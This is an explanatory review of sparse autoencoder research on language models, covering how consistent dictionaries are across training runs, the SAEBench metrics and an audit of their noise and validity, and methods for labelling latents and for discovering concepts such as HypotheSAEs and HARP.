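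Dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while dictionaries of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had convincing labels. One, with a labelling score of 0.865, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

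Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement between small dictionaries of this older type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

Their results also count against Korznikov and colleagues' idea that ordinary training barely moves latents from their random starting points. The evidence for that idea came from the first 10% of a training run. Independent random starting points are almost perpendicular, so if two latents moved towards the same concept but each kept a similarity of 0.8 with its own starting point, their similarity to each other would reach only about $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. If two latents are shared at a similarity of 0.7, at least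 one of them must have moved further.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2. They used a looser matching rule, comparing only decoder directions and allowing several latents to share a match. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

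Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. That ratio more than made up for the unstable latents firing less often (on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%). The two groups also had different kinds of labels, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones.

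Even the unstable latents are not just noise. Together they occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divides it differently. Suppose one dictionary has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has latents along

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The two sets of latents span the same space, but no latent in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none match. In a test with artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that all instability in real models arises this way.

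A low benchmark score for one latent may therefore depend on chance in training. Another run might have placed a latent closer to the concept, or a probe on several latents might recover the concept from the same region. Pooling latents from many runs can reduce the role of chance. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that reappeared most often and trained them briefly. These dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones.

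Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which automatic labelling fails to do. In dictionaries for a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' labels could still score well. But a stable latent can misrepresent the model's features. If the lowest training loss comes from tilting the "bridge" latent towards "Golden Gate", or from combining "blue" and "square" in one latent, training pushes every run towards the same mistake.

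## SAEBench and the audit of its metrics

Designers of new kinds of sparse autoencoders have mostly judged whether they are better than earlier ones by comparing reconstruction errors at the same level of sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) regard this comparison as necessary but not sufficient in *SAEBench*. They note that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, yet explain nothing about the model.

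SAEBench includes tests of what a dictionary is useful for, and it has become the standard way to compare designs. In May 2026 Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, published an audit in which he advised researchers to stop using two of its tests.

### Eight tests for one dictionary

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
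| Automatic labelling | how well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires |
| Sparse probing | how well one, two or five latents detect a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | how far other latents take over the work of a first-letter latent |
| RAVEL | whether swapping latents changes one attribute of a city or Nobel laureate and no others |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and nothing else |
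| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | whether removing latents takes a bias out of a probe |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | whether removing the latents for one class harms only the probe for that class |

Loss recovered compares three values of the language model's prediction loss: its ordinary loss $H_{\text{orig}}$, its loss $H^*$ with the reconstruction, and its loss $H_0$ when the activation is set to zero. The score is

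$$\frac{H_0-H^*}{H_0-H_{\text{orig}}}.$$

If the three losses are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is 9.8/10 = 0.98. Setting an activation to zero raises the loss so much that even a noticeable increase, such as from 2.5 to 2.7, leaves the score close to 1.

Several of the other tests modify older ones. The absorption measure now counts partial and shared absorption, which the original missed. If the main S latent supplies 1 unit of the S direction in "short" and other latents supply 3, the word's absorption score is 0.75. The RAVEL test chooses latents with a trained mask instead of a probe. A supervised method scored 0.87 on it, while Chanin measured about 0.70 for two public Gemma Scope dictionaries. An intervention that does nothing would score about 0.5.

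The unlearning test is the narrowest of the eight because Gemma-2-2B answered only one of the existing question sets, on biology, well enough for it to be usable. A dictionary's score is the model's lowest accuracy on those questions across 16 settings, counting only settings that keep accuracy on other subjects above 99%. Karvonen and colleagues do not describe using separate questions to choose the setting, so some of the apparent unlearning may be due to chance.

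SAEBench trained seven dictionary designs at three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity, on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* puts the total at 252 dictionaries. Every dictionary was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data cannot explain differences in scores.

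### Which designs did best

Among the largest dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. This holds for 40 to 200 active latents per token, roughly the range researchers normally use. On absorption and SCR, it led by 30% to 40%. But with fewer than 100 active latents, it ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered.

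This is the main evidence for the paper's central finding that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve practical scores. Other designs show the same pattern on a smaller scale. For example, gated autoencoders recovered more of the loss than P-anneal ones but showed more feature absorption.

The oldest design, which uses a plain ReLU, recovered the least loss and came last on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But its large versions with more than 200 active latents had the best scores when a probe could use only one latent. The five designs other than ReLU and Matryoshka were often hard to tell apart on the practical tests.

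Larger dictionaries recovered more of the loss and had latents that were easier to label, but most designs scored worse on absorption and SCR as they grew. Matryoshka autoencoders mostly held steady or improved on these two metrics. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from feature splitting, which the nested dictionaries of the Matryoshka design should limit.

These results depend on the model and on details of training. The Matryoshka design's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts only weakly. In the suite's first version, from December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU autoencoders showed relatively little feature absorption. After they improved the training method, the same design showed the most. They believe the earlier dictionaries scored well because many of their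 latents were dead.

### Removing latents from a probe's input

SCR and TPP are new to SAEBench. Both remove latents from an activation and measure what a linear probe can still read from it. To remove a set $L$ of latents, the researchers subtract their contributions from the activation:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\in L}f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Removing latents does not change the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Karvonen and colleagues chose removal because it is a more demanding test than steering. Steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if many others also carry the concept, but removing latents erases a concept only if nearly all the latents that carry it are removed.

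TPP works as follows:

1. Take texts that each belong to one class, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers.
2. For each profession, train a linear probe that separates it from the rest.
3. Find the latents that contribute most to each probe. The paper's main results use 20.
4. Remove the dentist latents and measure how much the accuracy of every probe falls.
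5. Subtract the average fall in the other probes from the fall in the dentist probe.
6. Do the same for the other professions and average the results.

If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the latents for class $i$ are gone, the score is

$$\text{TPP}=\underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})-\underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j-A_{i,j}).$$

(The SAEBench paper prints both differences the other way round, which would give a good dictionary a negative score. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) has the signs as above.)

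If removing the 20 dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.65 and the accuracy of the other four probes by an average of 0.05, the score for dentists is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The score would be lower if the dictionary divided "dentist" among hundreds of latents, because removing 20 would barely affect the probe. It would also be lower if the 20 latents represented something that several professions share, such as having a university degree, because the accuracy of all the probes would then fall together.

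SCR starts from a probe with a deliberate bias:

1. Take biographies of professors and nurses, with the gender of each person.
2. Train a probe to tell the professions apart using only male professors and female nurses. It can succeed by reading profession, gender or both.
3. Train a second probe for gender and find the latents that contribute most to it.
4. Remove these latents and test the biased probe on a balanced set, which also includes female professors and male nurses.
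5. Compare the improvement with the largest one possible.

The score is

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{a-b}{c-b}.$$

Here $b$ is the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set before the removal, $a$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $c$ is the accuracy of a probe that learned profession directly. If these are 0.65, 0.77 and 0.95, removing the latents closes 0.12 of the 0.30 gap, so the score is 0.40. The suite repeats this with other pairs of professions and with product reviews, where the misleading signal is whether the review is positive.

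SCR automates an earlier method in which a person inspects the latents and removes those irrelevant to the task, so it resembles something people might want to use a dictionary for.

Karvonen and colleagues themselves got an odd result with TPP when they trained dictionaries on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The dictionaries for the random copy scored higher. They warn against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the random copy are less accurate to begin with. But a less accurate probe has less accuracy to lose, so this does not obviously explain the higher scores.

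### Scoring the same dictionary five times

Chanin audited SCR, TPP, automatic labelling, RAVEL and two kinds of sparse probing. The original sparse probing metric has 35 tasks from five datasets, and the one the suite added later uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

The audit's simplest check runs each test five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Any change in the dictionary's score is therefore noise from the test.

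| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113-task probe, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automatic labelling | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
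| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The variation is the standard deviation divided by the average score. TPP's 23% looks extreme partly because its scores are close to zero. In absolute terms, TPP is about as noisy as SCR with 500 latents.

The last column is more useful, because it gives the smallest gap between two dictionaries that is unlikely to be noise. If a single score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. With a known $s$, the usual 95% limit would be 1.96 times that. Chanin had to estimate $s$ from five runs and so uses the larger multiplier of 2.78, which gives

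$$2.78\times s\sqrt2\approx3.93\,s.$$

Suppose dictionary A scores 0.09 on TPP with 50 latents and dictionary B scores 0.15. B's score is two thirds higher, but the gap of 0.06 is smaller than $3.93\times0.021=0.083$, so two equally good dictionaries could easily produce it. Running the test three times on each dictionary and averaging would lower the limit to about $2.27\,s$, or 0.048, and B's lead would then count. (The audit gives $1.6\,s$ for three runs, which does not match its own formula.)

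These limits do not carry over well to other models. With 50 latents, TPP had standard deviations of 0.021 and 0.025 on two Gemma dictionaries, but 0.006 on a GPT-2 dictionary and 0.003 on a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary. The variation on the GPT-2 and Llama dictionaries was 6% or 7%, so the figure of 23% partly reflects the choice of Gemma.

The limits also apply only to two particular dictionaries. A claim that one *design* is better must also allow for differences between training runs, which can be larger than those between repeated tests of the same dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained the same kind of dictionary from five seeds. In one set, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.004 on the 113-task probe with one latent and 0.009 on RAVEL, while re-running each test on Chanin's dictionary gave 0.001 for both.

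### Scores during training

An autoencoder's scores should generally improve as it trains. To check this, Chanin trained four autoencoders, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the tests on 28 snapshots of each one. Scores rose for automatic labelling and both kinds of sparse probing, as did RAVEL's combined score.

During training, TPP rose when the test removed ten latents or fewer, but fell on all four dictionaries when it removed 50 or more. SCR with ten latents fell on both BatchTopK dictionaries, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. With 500 latents, the dictionaries appeared to get worse with training on both tests.

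Scores could fall even if a test is sound. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and it might gradually divide concepts among more latents, so that removing a fixed number would remove less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues give a similar explanation for the falling scores of larger dictionaries. The decline is still a serious problem for anyone who uses these scores as a general measure of quality. The tests' rankings of the four dictionaries also changed with the number of latents removed.

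In practice, designers usually compare dictionaries that are more alike. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three seeds. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes were sampled at each training step. For every score, Chanin split the variance into differences between variants, between seeds and between snapshots of the same run.

There were 34 scores, counting each setting of each test separately. The variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of them. Pure noise would reach that level less than once in 1,000 tries. Three of the seven concern reconstruction, and a fourth is the share of latents that are not dead. The other three involve concepts: the 113-task probe with one latent, the same probe with five, and RAVEL's combined score. The variants accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in these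 three.

For nine of the 34 scores, the best variant was different for each seed, which is fewer than the 13 or so expected if every winner were random. The four variants may also represent concepts about equally well, in which case the tests would have little difference to detect. The variants do differ in reconstruction, since reconstruction scores ranked them in the same order every time.

The tests agreed much more closely when the dictionaries differed more. The average rank correlation between two scores was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries and 0.08 for the four similar variants. SAEBench can therefore help in choosing between very different designs, but a small lead for a modified version of one design is weak evidence of improvement without several training runs.

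### Checking scores against known features

A noise-free test could still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench, whose true features are known. The autoencoders span five designs and seven sparsity levels. The audit also includes a perfect dictionary containing the 4,096 most common true features and their exact strengths.

The table gives rank correlations between each test's score and the autoencoders' matched cosine similarity with the true features. A good test should have a high positive correlation.

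| Test | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for a combination of features (1, 4 or 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With ten latents removed, SCR tracked the truth about as well as sparse probing did, yet it ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, possibly because the misleading signal in these tasks is a single feature or a pair of features. A perfect dictionary needs to lose only one or two latents, so removing the other eight or nine can only do harm. The same problem might explain why better dictionaries scored worse when the test removed hundreds of latents.

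TPP scores with ten latents were unrelated to quality. With more latents the relationship was stronger, but at those settings the score falls during training. TPP also correlated more strongly with quality on features too rare for a dictionary of this size to include (0.42, 0.75 and 0.71), although a good test should show no relationship on such features.

Sparse probing scores tracked dictionary quality but levelled off among good dictionaries. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their matched cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This ceiling may matter less on real text, where the 113-task probe scored only 0.80 with five latents.

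Chanin also varied the artificial data, for example by making features fire more often. SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three such versions. Each version had only five trained autoencoders and one set of tasks, so these figures are much less certain than those in the table.

### Directions that probing cannot check

The tests that did well in the audit don't detect wrong decoder directions. In another experiment, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary, so that every latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. Automatic labelling and both kinds of sparse probing gave almost the same scores as before, because they use only how strongly latents fire. SCR fell from 0.21 to zero, TPP from 0.05 to almost zero, and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29.

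SCR and TPP can thus detect a badly broken dictionary, even though they are poor at ranking working ones. Using only the probes would leave no check on whether the directions are right, which matters for steering. RAVEL is the only audited test that both responded to the shuffled directions and gave steady scores, but it covers just a few attributes of cities and Nobel laureates. Its two components, the share of answers that changed as intended and the share that rightly stayed the same, are also much noisier than the combined score. Each had a standard deviation of almost 0.02 between runs, but these errors mostly cancelled in the average.

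Chanin could not check RAVEL or automatic labelling against known features, because both need real text. The audit does not cover absorption, which diagnoses a single fault, or unlearning, which needs a chat model. The experiments on training used one layer of one language model, and the comparison of designs used a single seed. The standard for success was also lenient, because a test only had to track either the directions of the true features or when they fire. For example, sparse probing for a single feature with 16 latents correlated with the directions, but its correlation with firing F1 was −0.22. Passing the audit is therefore weak evidence that a test measures quality on a real model.

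The audit weakens the case for the Matryoshka design, because two of the design's five wins on SAEBench came from SCR and TPP. The case is still good, since the design's wins on RAVEL and sparse probing came from more reliable tests and it came closest to the true features on SynthSAEBench. Noise may also partly explain why reconstruction failed to predict practical scores, because noise lowers the agreement between any two rankings. But reconstruction was a poor guide on SynthSAEBench too.

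### Use of the suite since the audit

The suite's software still offers both criticised tests, SCR and TPP. *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the page for version 0.6.0, lists them beside the newer 113-task probe. The page recommends training several dictionaries at different sparsities, along with comparable baselines, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity.

Researchers also continue to report SCR and TPP. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports both with 20 latents, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, from November, uses up to 100. In the audit, TPP scores fell during training for all four dictionaries at 50 and 100 latents, and SCR's correlation with true quality was already negative at 50.

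*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, also from October, is closer to what the audit recommends. Its SAEBench comparison uses only the 113-task probe and RAVEL, and reports how much each score varies across five training runs.

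## Scoring features when no concept list is given

Most of SAEBench's tests use concepts chosen in advance, such as professions or first letters, so a latent that captures a real but unlisted concept gets no credit. Yet finding unlisted concepts is the main reason to train a dictionary without labels, since a researcher who already has labels can fit a probe.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the poor benchmark results and the continued enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders concern different tasks. In detection, steering and unlearning, the researcher starts with a concept and can specify it with labelled examples or a prompt, so simpler methods do well. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concept. It may be a familiar one, such as surprise, but the researcher may not have guessed that it predicts clicks on headlines.

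One study examined how a language model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active as soon as the model had written that line, and the second line ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and interventions supported this. A researcher working from a fixed concept list would have found this latent only if the list included rabbits.

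Errors also matter less in discovery. If a latent for surprise misses half of the headlines that express surprise, a detector built on it will miss them too. But a researcher who gets the idea of surprise from the latent can label the headlines and check whether surprise predicts clicks, without using the latent again.

Peng and colleagues discuss two objections. The most important problems may involve known concepts, as steering does, and the division may be too neat, since better ways of choosing latents have improved steering. A further problem is that if researchers discard a latent once it has given them an idea, their success shows only that the latent was a useful hint, not that it detects its concept accurately or that a model uses it.

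The argument also requires dictionaries to be better at discovery than the alternatives. Kantamneni and colleagues could also trace the extra full stops in ChatGPT's texts with logistic regression, though less easily. One of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues cite, HypotheSAEs, is their own method.

### Automatic labelling

Before anyone can discover a concept with a latent, someone has to work out what the latent responds to. Dictionaries are too large for people to do this by hand, so researchers use language models:

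1. Run a large collection of texts through the model and record where the latent fires.
2. Show a language model, the labeller, some of the activating texts and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to another language model, the judge, with texts that the labeller has not seen.
4. Ask the judge where the latent fires, and compare its answers with the truth.

In *detection*, the judge predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a text. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the latent fires on a highlighted token. In *simulation*, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on a given token, which takes more compute and a more capable judge.

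Testing on held-out texts reveals when a description fits only the examples the labeller saw, but it may not reveal when a description is too broad. Suppose a latent fires only on golden retrievers and the labeller writes "dogs". If the judge sees 100 activating texts and 100 random ones, two of which mention other dogs, it can classify 99% of them correctly. If the 100 random texts are replaced with texts about other breeds, it will classify only 50% correctly.

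A high score is also weak evidence about the model, because partly random dictionaries score nearly as well as trained ones and the scores only weakly predict how well features work for steering.

An accurate description of a latent may not distinguish it from other latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined short labels that researchers had written for 722 latents in two language models. Only 235 of the labels were different, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 latents, although the researchers' notes sometimes added distinctions, such as firing mainly in scientific contexts.

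These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary. Many of the labels concern singular and plural nouns and verbs, so the sample seems concentrated on one part of grammar. More than half of the repeated labels also span several layers, and a model that carries the same information through its layers should have similar latents in each. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much, but did not test this.

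McCann proposes a stricter score. The judge sees two texts, one that activates only the latent and one that activates only a similar neighbour, and uses the latent's description to decide which is which. A description that fits both texts equally well scores about 0.5. Someone still has to decide how fine the distinctions should be, because a user may only need to know that a latent responds to "plural nouns".

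Labels can also come from a latent's direction instead of its activating texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds the latent's decoder direction to a language model's activations and trains the model to write the description. For one latent, the published label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method produced "forever". The new label was more precise, because the strongest activations were all on the word "forever".

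On 1,000 latents not seen in training, the best version of the model agreed with the published label 52.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the same model without this training. The published labels were also machine-written, so the agreement rate doesn't show which labels are right. But unlike ordinary labels, the model's labels would change if someone shuffled the decoder directions, as Chanin did.

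### Finding the intruder

A latent may get a low labelling score because its description is poor, even if the latent itself is clear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by leaving out the description. They show a person or a language model five short texts and ask which is the odd one out. Four of the texts activate the latent, and the fifth activates only other latents. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

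The two EleutherAI researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model. Their average accuracy was 65%, rising to 78% when the activating texts came from the top tenth of the latent's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents much as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

The human judges saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per latent. With 15 sets, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the averages are more reliable than the scores of individual latents. The judges also knew a lot about autoencoders, and other people might find the patterns harder to see.

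Paulo and Belrose also tried a measure that takes much less compute, which checks whether a small text-embedding model places the activating texts close together. Its scores were mostly near chance and had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human results, probably because the embedding model can't focus on the tokens where the latent fires.

A variant of the intruder test measures whether a latent means the same thing when it fires weakly. All five texts activate the latent, but one does so at a different strength. If content didn't vary with strength, accuracy would be about 20%. When four texts came from the top tenth of activations and one from the bottom tenth, the language model Llama 3.1 70B identified the different one 51% of the time. Weak firings therefore often differ recognisably from strong ones, as they do for the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

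The intruder test can show that activating texts have something in common, but not what that is. It also cannot identify texts where the latent should have fired but did not.

### Writing new texts for a latent

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, look for those missed texts. They define a latent's sensitivity as the chance that it fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it, and they estimate it without writing a description:

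1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the latent, ten of them the strongest examples.
2. Ask GPT-4.1 mini to write ten new texts like them.
3. Run the new texts through the model and count the share on which the latent fires.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. They sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired when the passages were cut short. Of these, 1,347 had automatic labelling scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of those had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

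Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable latents with poor sensitivity, though the 82 are only 6% of the group. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. With ten independent texts, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

A latent might also fail because GPT-4.1 mini wrote unsuitable texts. People rated new texts, without knowing their source, to test this. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Obviously unsuitable texts therefore don't explain most of the failures. But the raters may see a broader pattern than the one the latent follows. For example, suppose a latent fires on watermelons only in recipes. If GPT-4.1 mini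 writes about watermelons in other contexts and the raters accept those texts, the latent will look insensitive even if it is reliable.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as dictionary size increased in all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka. Feature absorption may partly explain this, but the test would miss some cases of it. For example, the S latent would probably score well even though "short" does not activate it, because most new words beginning with S would. The test also excludes rare latents, which may include some of the most interesting discoveries.

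### From latents to hypotheses

Another approach is to use a dictionary to answer a real question and check the answer. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, look for concepts in a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. HypotheSAEs works in four steps:

1. Turn each text into an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text, and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings.
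2. Choose the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model compare texts that strongly activate each chosen latent with texts that do not activate it, and describe the difference. The description is the hypothesis.
4. Have a language model mark which unseen texts fit the description, and test whether those marks predict the outcome.

For numerical outcomes, step 2 finds the weights $\beta$ that minimise

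$$\frac1N\|\mathbf{y}-Z\beta\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|,$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ lists the outcomes of the $N$ texts and $Z$ holds the latents' strengths. The penalty sets most weights to zero, and the latents with nonzero weights remain.

Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much can go wrong between steps 2 and 4. Let $S$ be the difference in average outcome between texts where a latent fires and texts where it does not, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. Let $\hat S$ be the same difference for texts that do and do not fit the description. Then

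$$\hat S\ge S-\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{q},$$

where precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent's firings. The number $q$ is the share of texts without the concept or the share where the latent is silent, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a latent fires on 5% of headlines, and 62% of those beat a rival headline, compared with 48% of the others. $S$ is then 0.14. If the description has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, the error term is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. This exceeds $S$, so the formula does not guarantee any difference. With precision and recall both at 0.95, it guarantees a difference of at least 0.087. An ordinary description is not accurate enough for the proof to replace step 4.

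The researchers tested the method on headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock did better, while those that asked the reader a question did worse. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Choosing entries of the embedding directly, without the autoencoder, gave worse results, which is evidence that latents are easier to put into words than the raw embedding values.

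The test uses new texts, so a description cannot pass merely because its latent, out of thousands, happened to match the outcome by chance in the original texts. Passing shows that the described concept predicts the outcome, but not that the concept causes the outcome or that the latent detects the concept well. It also shows little about how language models work, since the dictionary describes embeddings of texts, not the steps a model takes to generate text.

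People still have to choose the outcome and the size of the dictionary. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) repeated the method with 4,096 latents for the speeches, but combined dictionaries of 256 and 32 for the headlines. People also have to choose which other differences between texts to control for. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds such controls into the choice of latents. Significance tests don't measure whether a finding is new or interesting. For example, the prediction that Democrats criticise tax breaks for the wealthy is correct but unsurprising.

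### Searching stored activations

A dictionary may not be necessary for discovery. In July 2026 Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, replaced it with a searchable store of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each saved with the surrounding text. Their system, HARP, gives a language model an activation without the text that produced it:

1. Find the stored activations most similar to this one and read their texts.
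2. Look for a shared theme, such as music.
3. Compute a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 for the theme, for example from the average of the matching activations.
4. Remove that direction from the original activation $\mathbf{a}$, which leaves $\mathbf{a}-(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$.
5. Search again. If the theme has disappeared from the results, accept it and look for the next one.

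The researchers compared HARP with a public dictionary for Gemma-2-9B on 200 summaries of US Congressional bills and 200 Wikipedia passages. Each method named five main concepts from the average activation over a passage. For the dictionary, a language model read the labels of the most active latents, with extra weight for rare ones. GPT-5 mini then judged how important the five concepts were and how well they covered the passage, once against the passage itself and once against concepts that people had written for it.

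HARP did better on all four scores for both sets of texts. Balasubramanian and Feizi report 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold gains in coverage, but do not say which comparison each figure refers to. They attribute part of HARP's lead to the dictionary's vague labels, so the latents themselves may be better than the result suggests.

Averaging the activations before encoding them may also put the dictionary at a disadvantage. Suppose a latent's input, before ReLU removes negative values, is 8 on one token and −1 on 19 others. The latent fires on that one token, but its average input is −0.55, so it does not fire on the average activation. Encoding each token first and then averaging the latent's outputs would give 0.4. Averaging was meant to bring out concepts that run through a whole passage, but a latent can represent such a concept and still fire on only a few of the passage's tokens.

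HARP's first store contained few legal documents and worked poorly on the bills, so the researchers added more that did not overlap with the test. They rightly present this as an advantage, because extending a dictionary requires more training, but it also means that they adapted HARP to the test's subject and left the dictionary unchanged. HARP's instructions also included sample concepts such as "Law and Crime" and "Castles", which could help it match the style of the human-written concepts.

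The test's reference concepts and scoring rules depend on human judgment. When GPT-5 mini compares concepts with the passage, "legal language" gets a low score even though it is true of every bill, because the rules favour concepts that distinguish one bill from another. Someone studying how a model recognises legal writing might want "legal language" to score high.

The result weakens the claim that discovery needs a dictionary, but HARP does not replace HypotheSAEs. HARP describes one activation at a time through a series of searches, whereas a dictionary gives every text in a collection values for the same latents, so a regression can relate those values to an outcome. Balasubramanian and Feizi did not test that use.

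One discovery test of HARP had a known answer. It used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "flame", without stating it. From a single activation, HARP found the word or a close relative 73% of the time, compared with 51% for the dictionary. A language model trained to answer questions about activations did best, at about 80%. Planting the answer removes the need for human-written reference concepts, but someone still has to decide whether a related word such as "fire" counts as a match for "flame".
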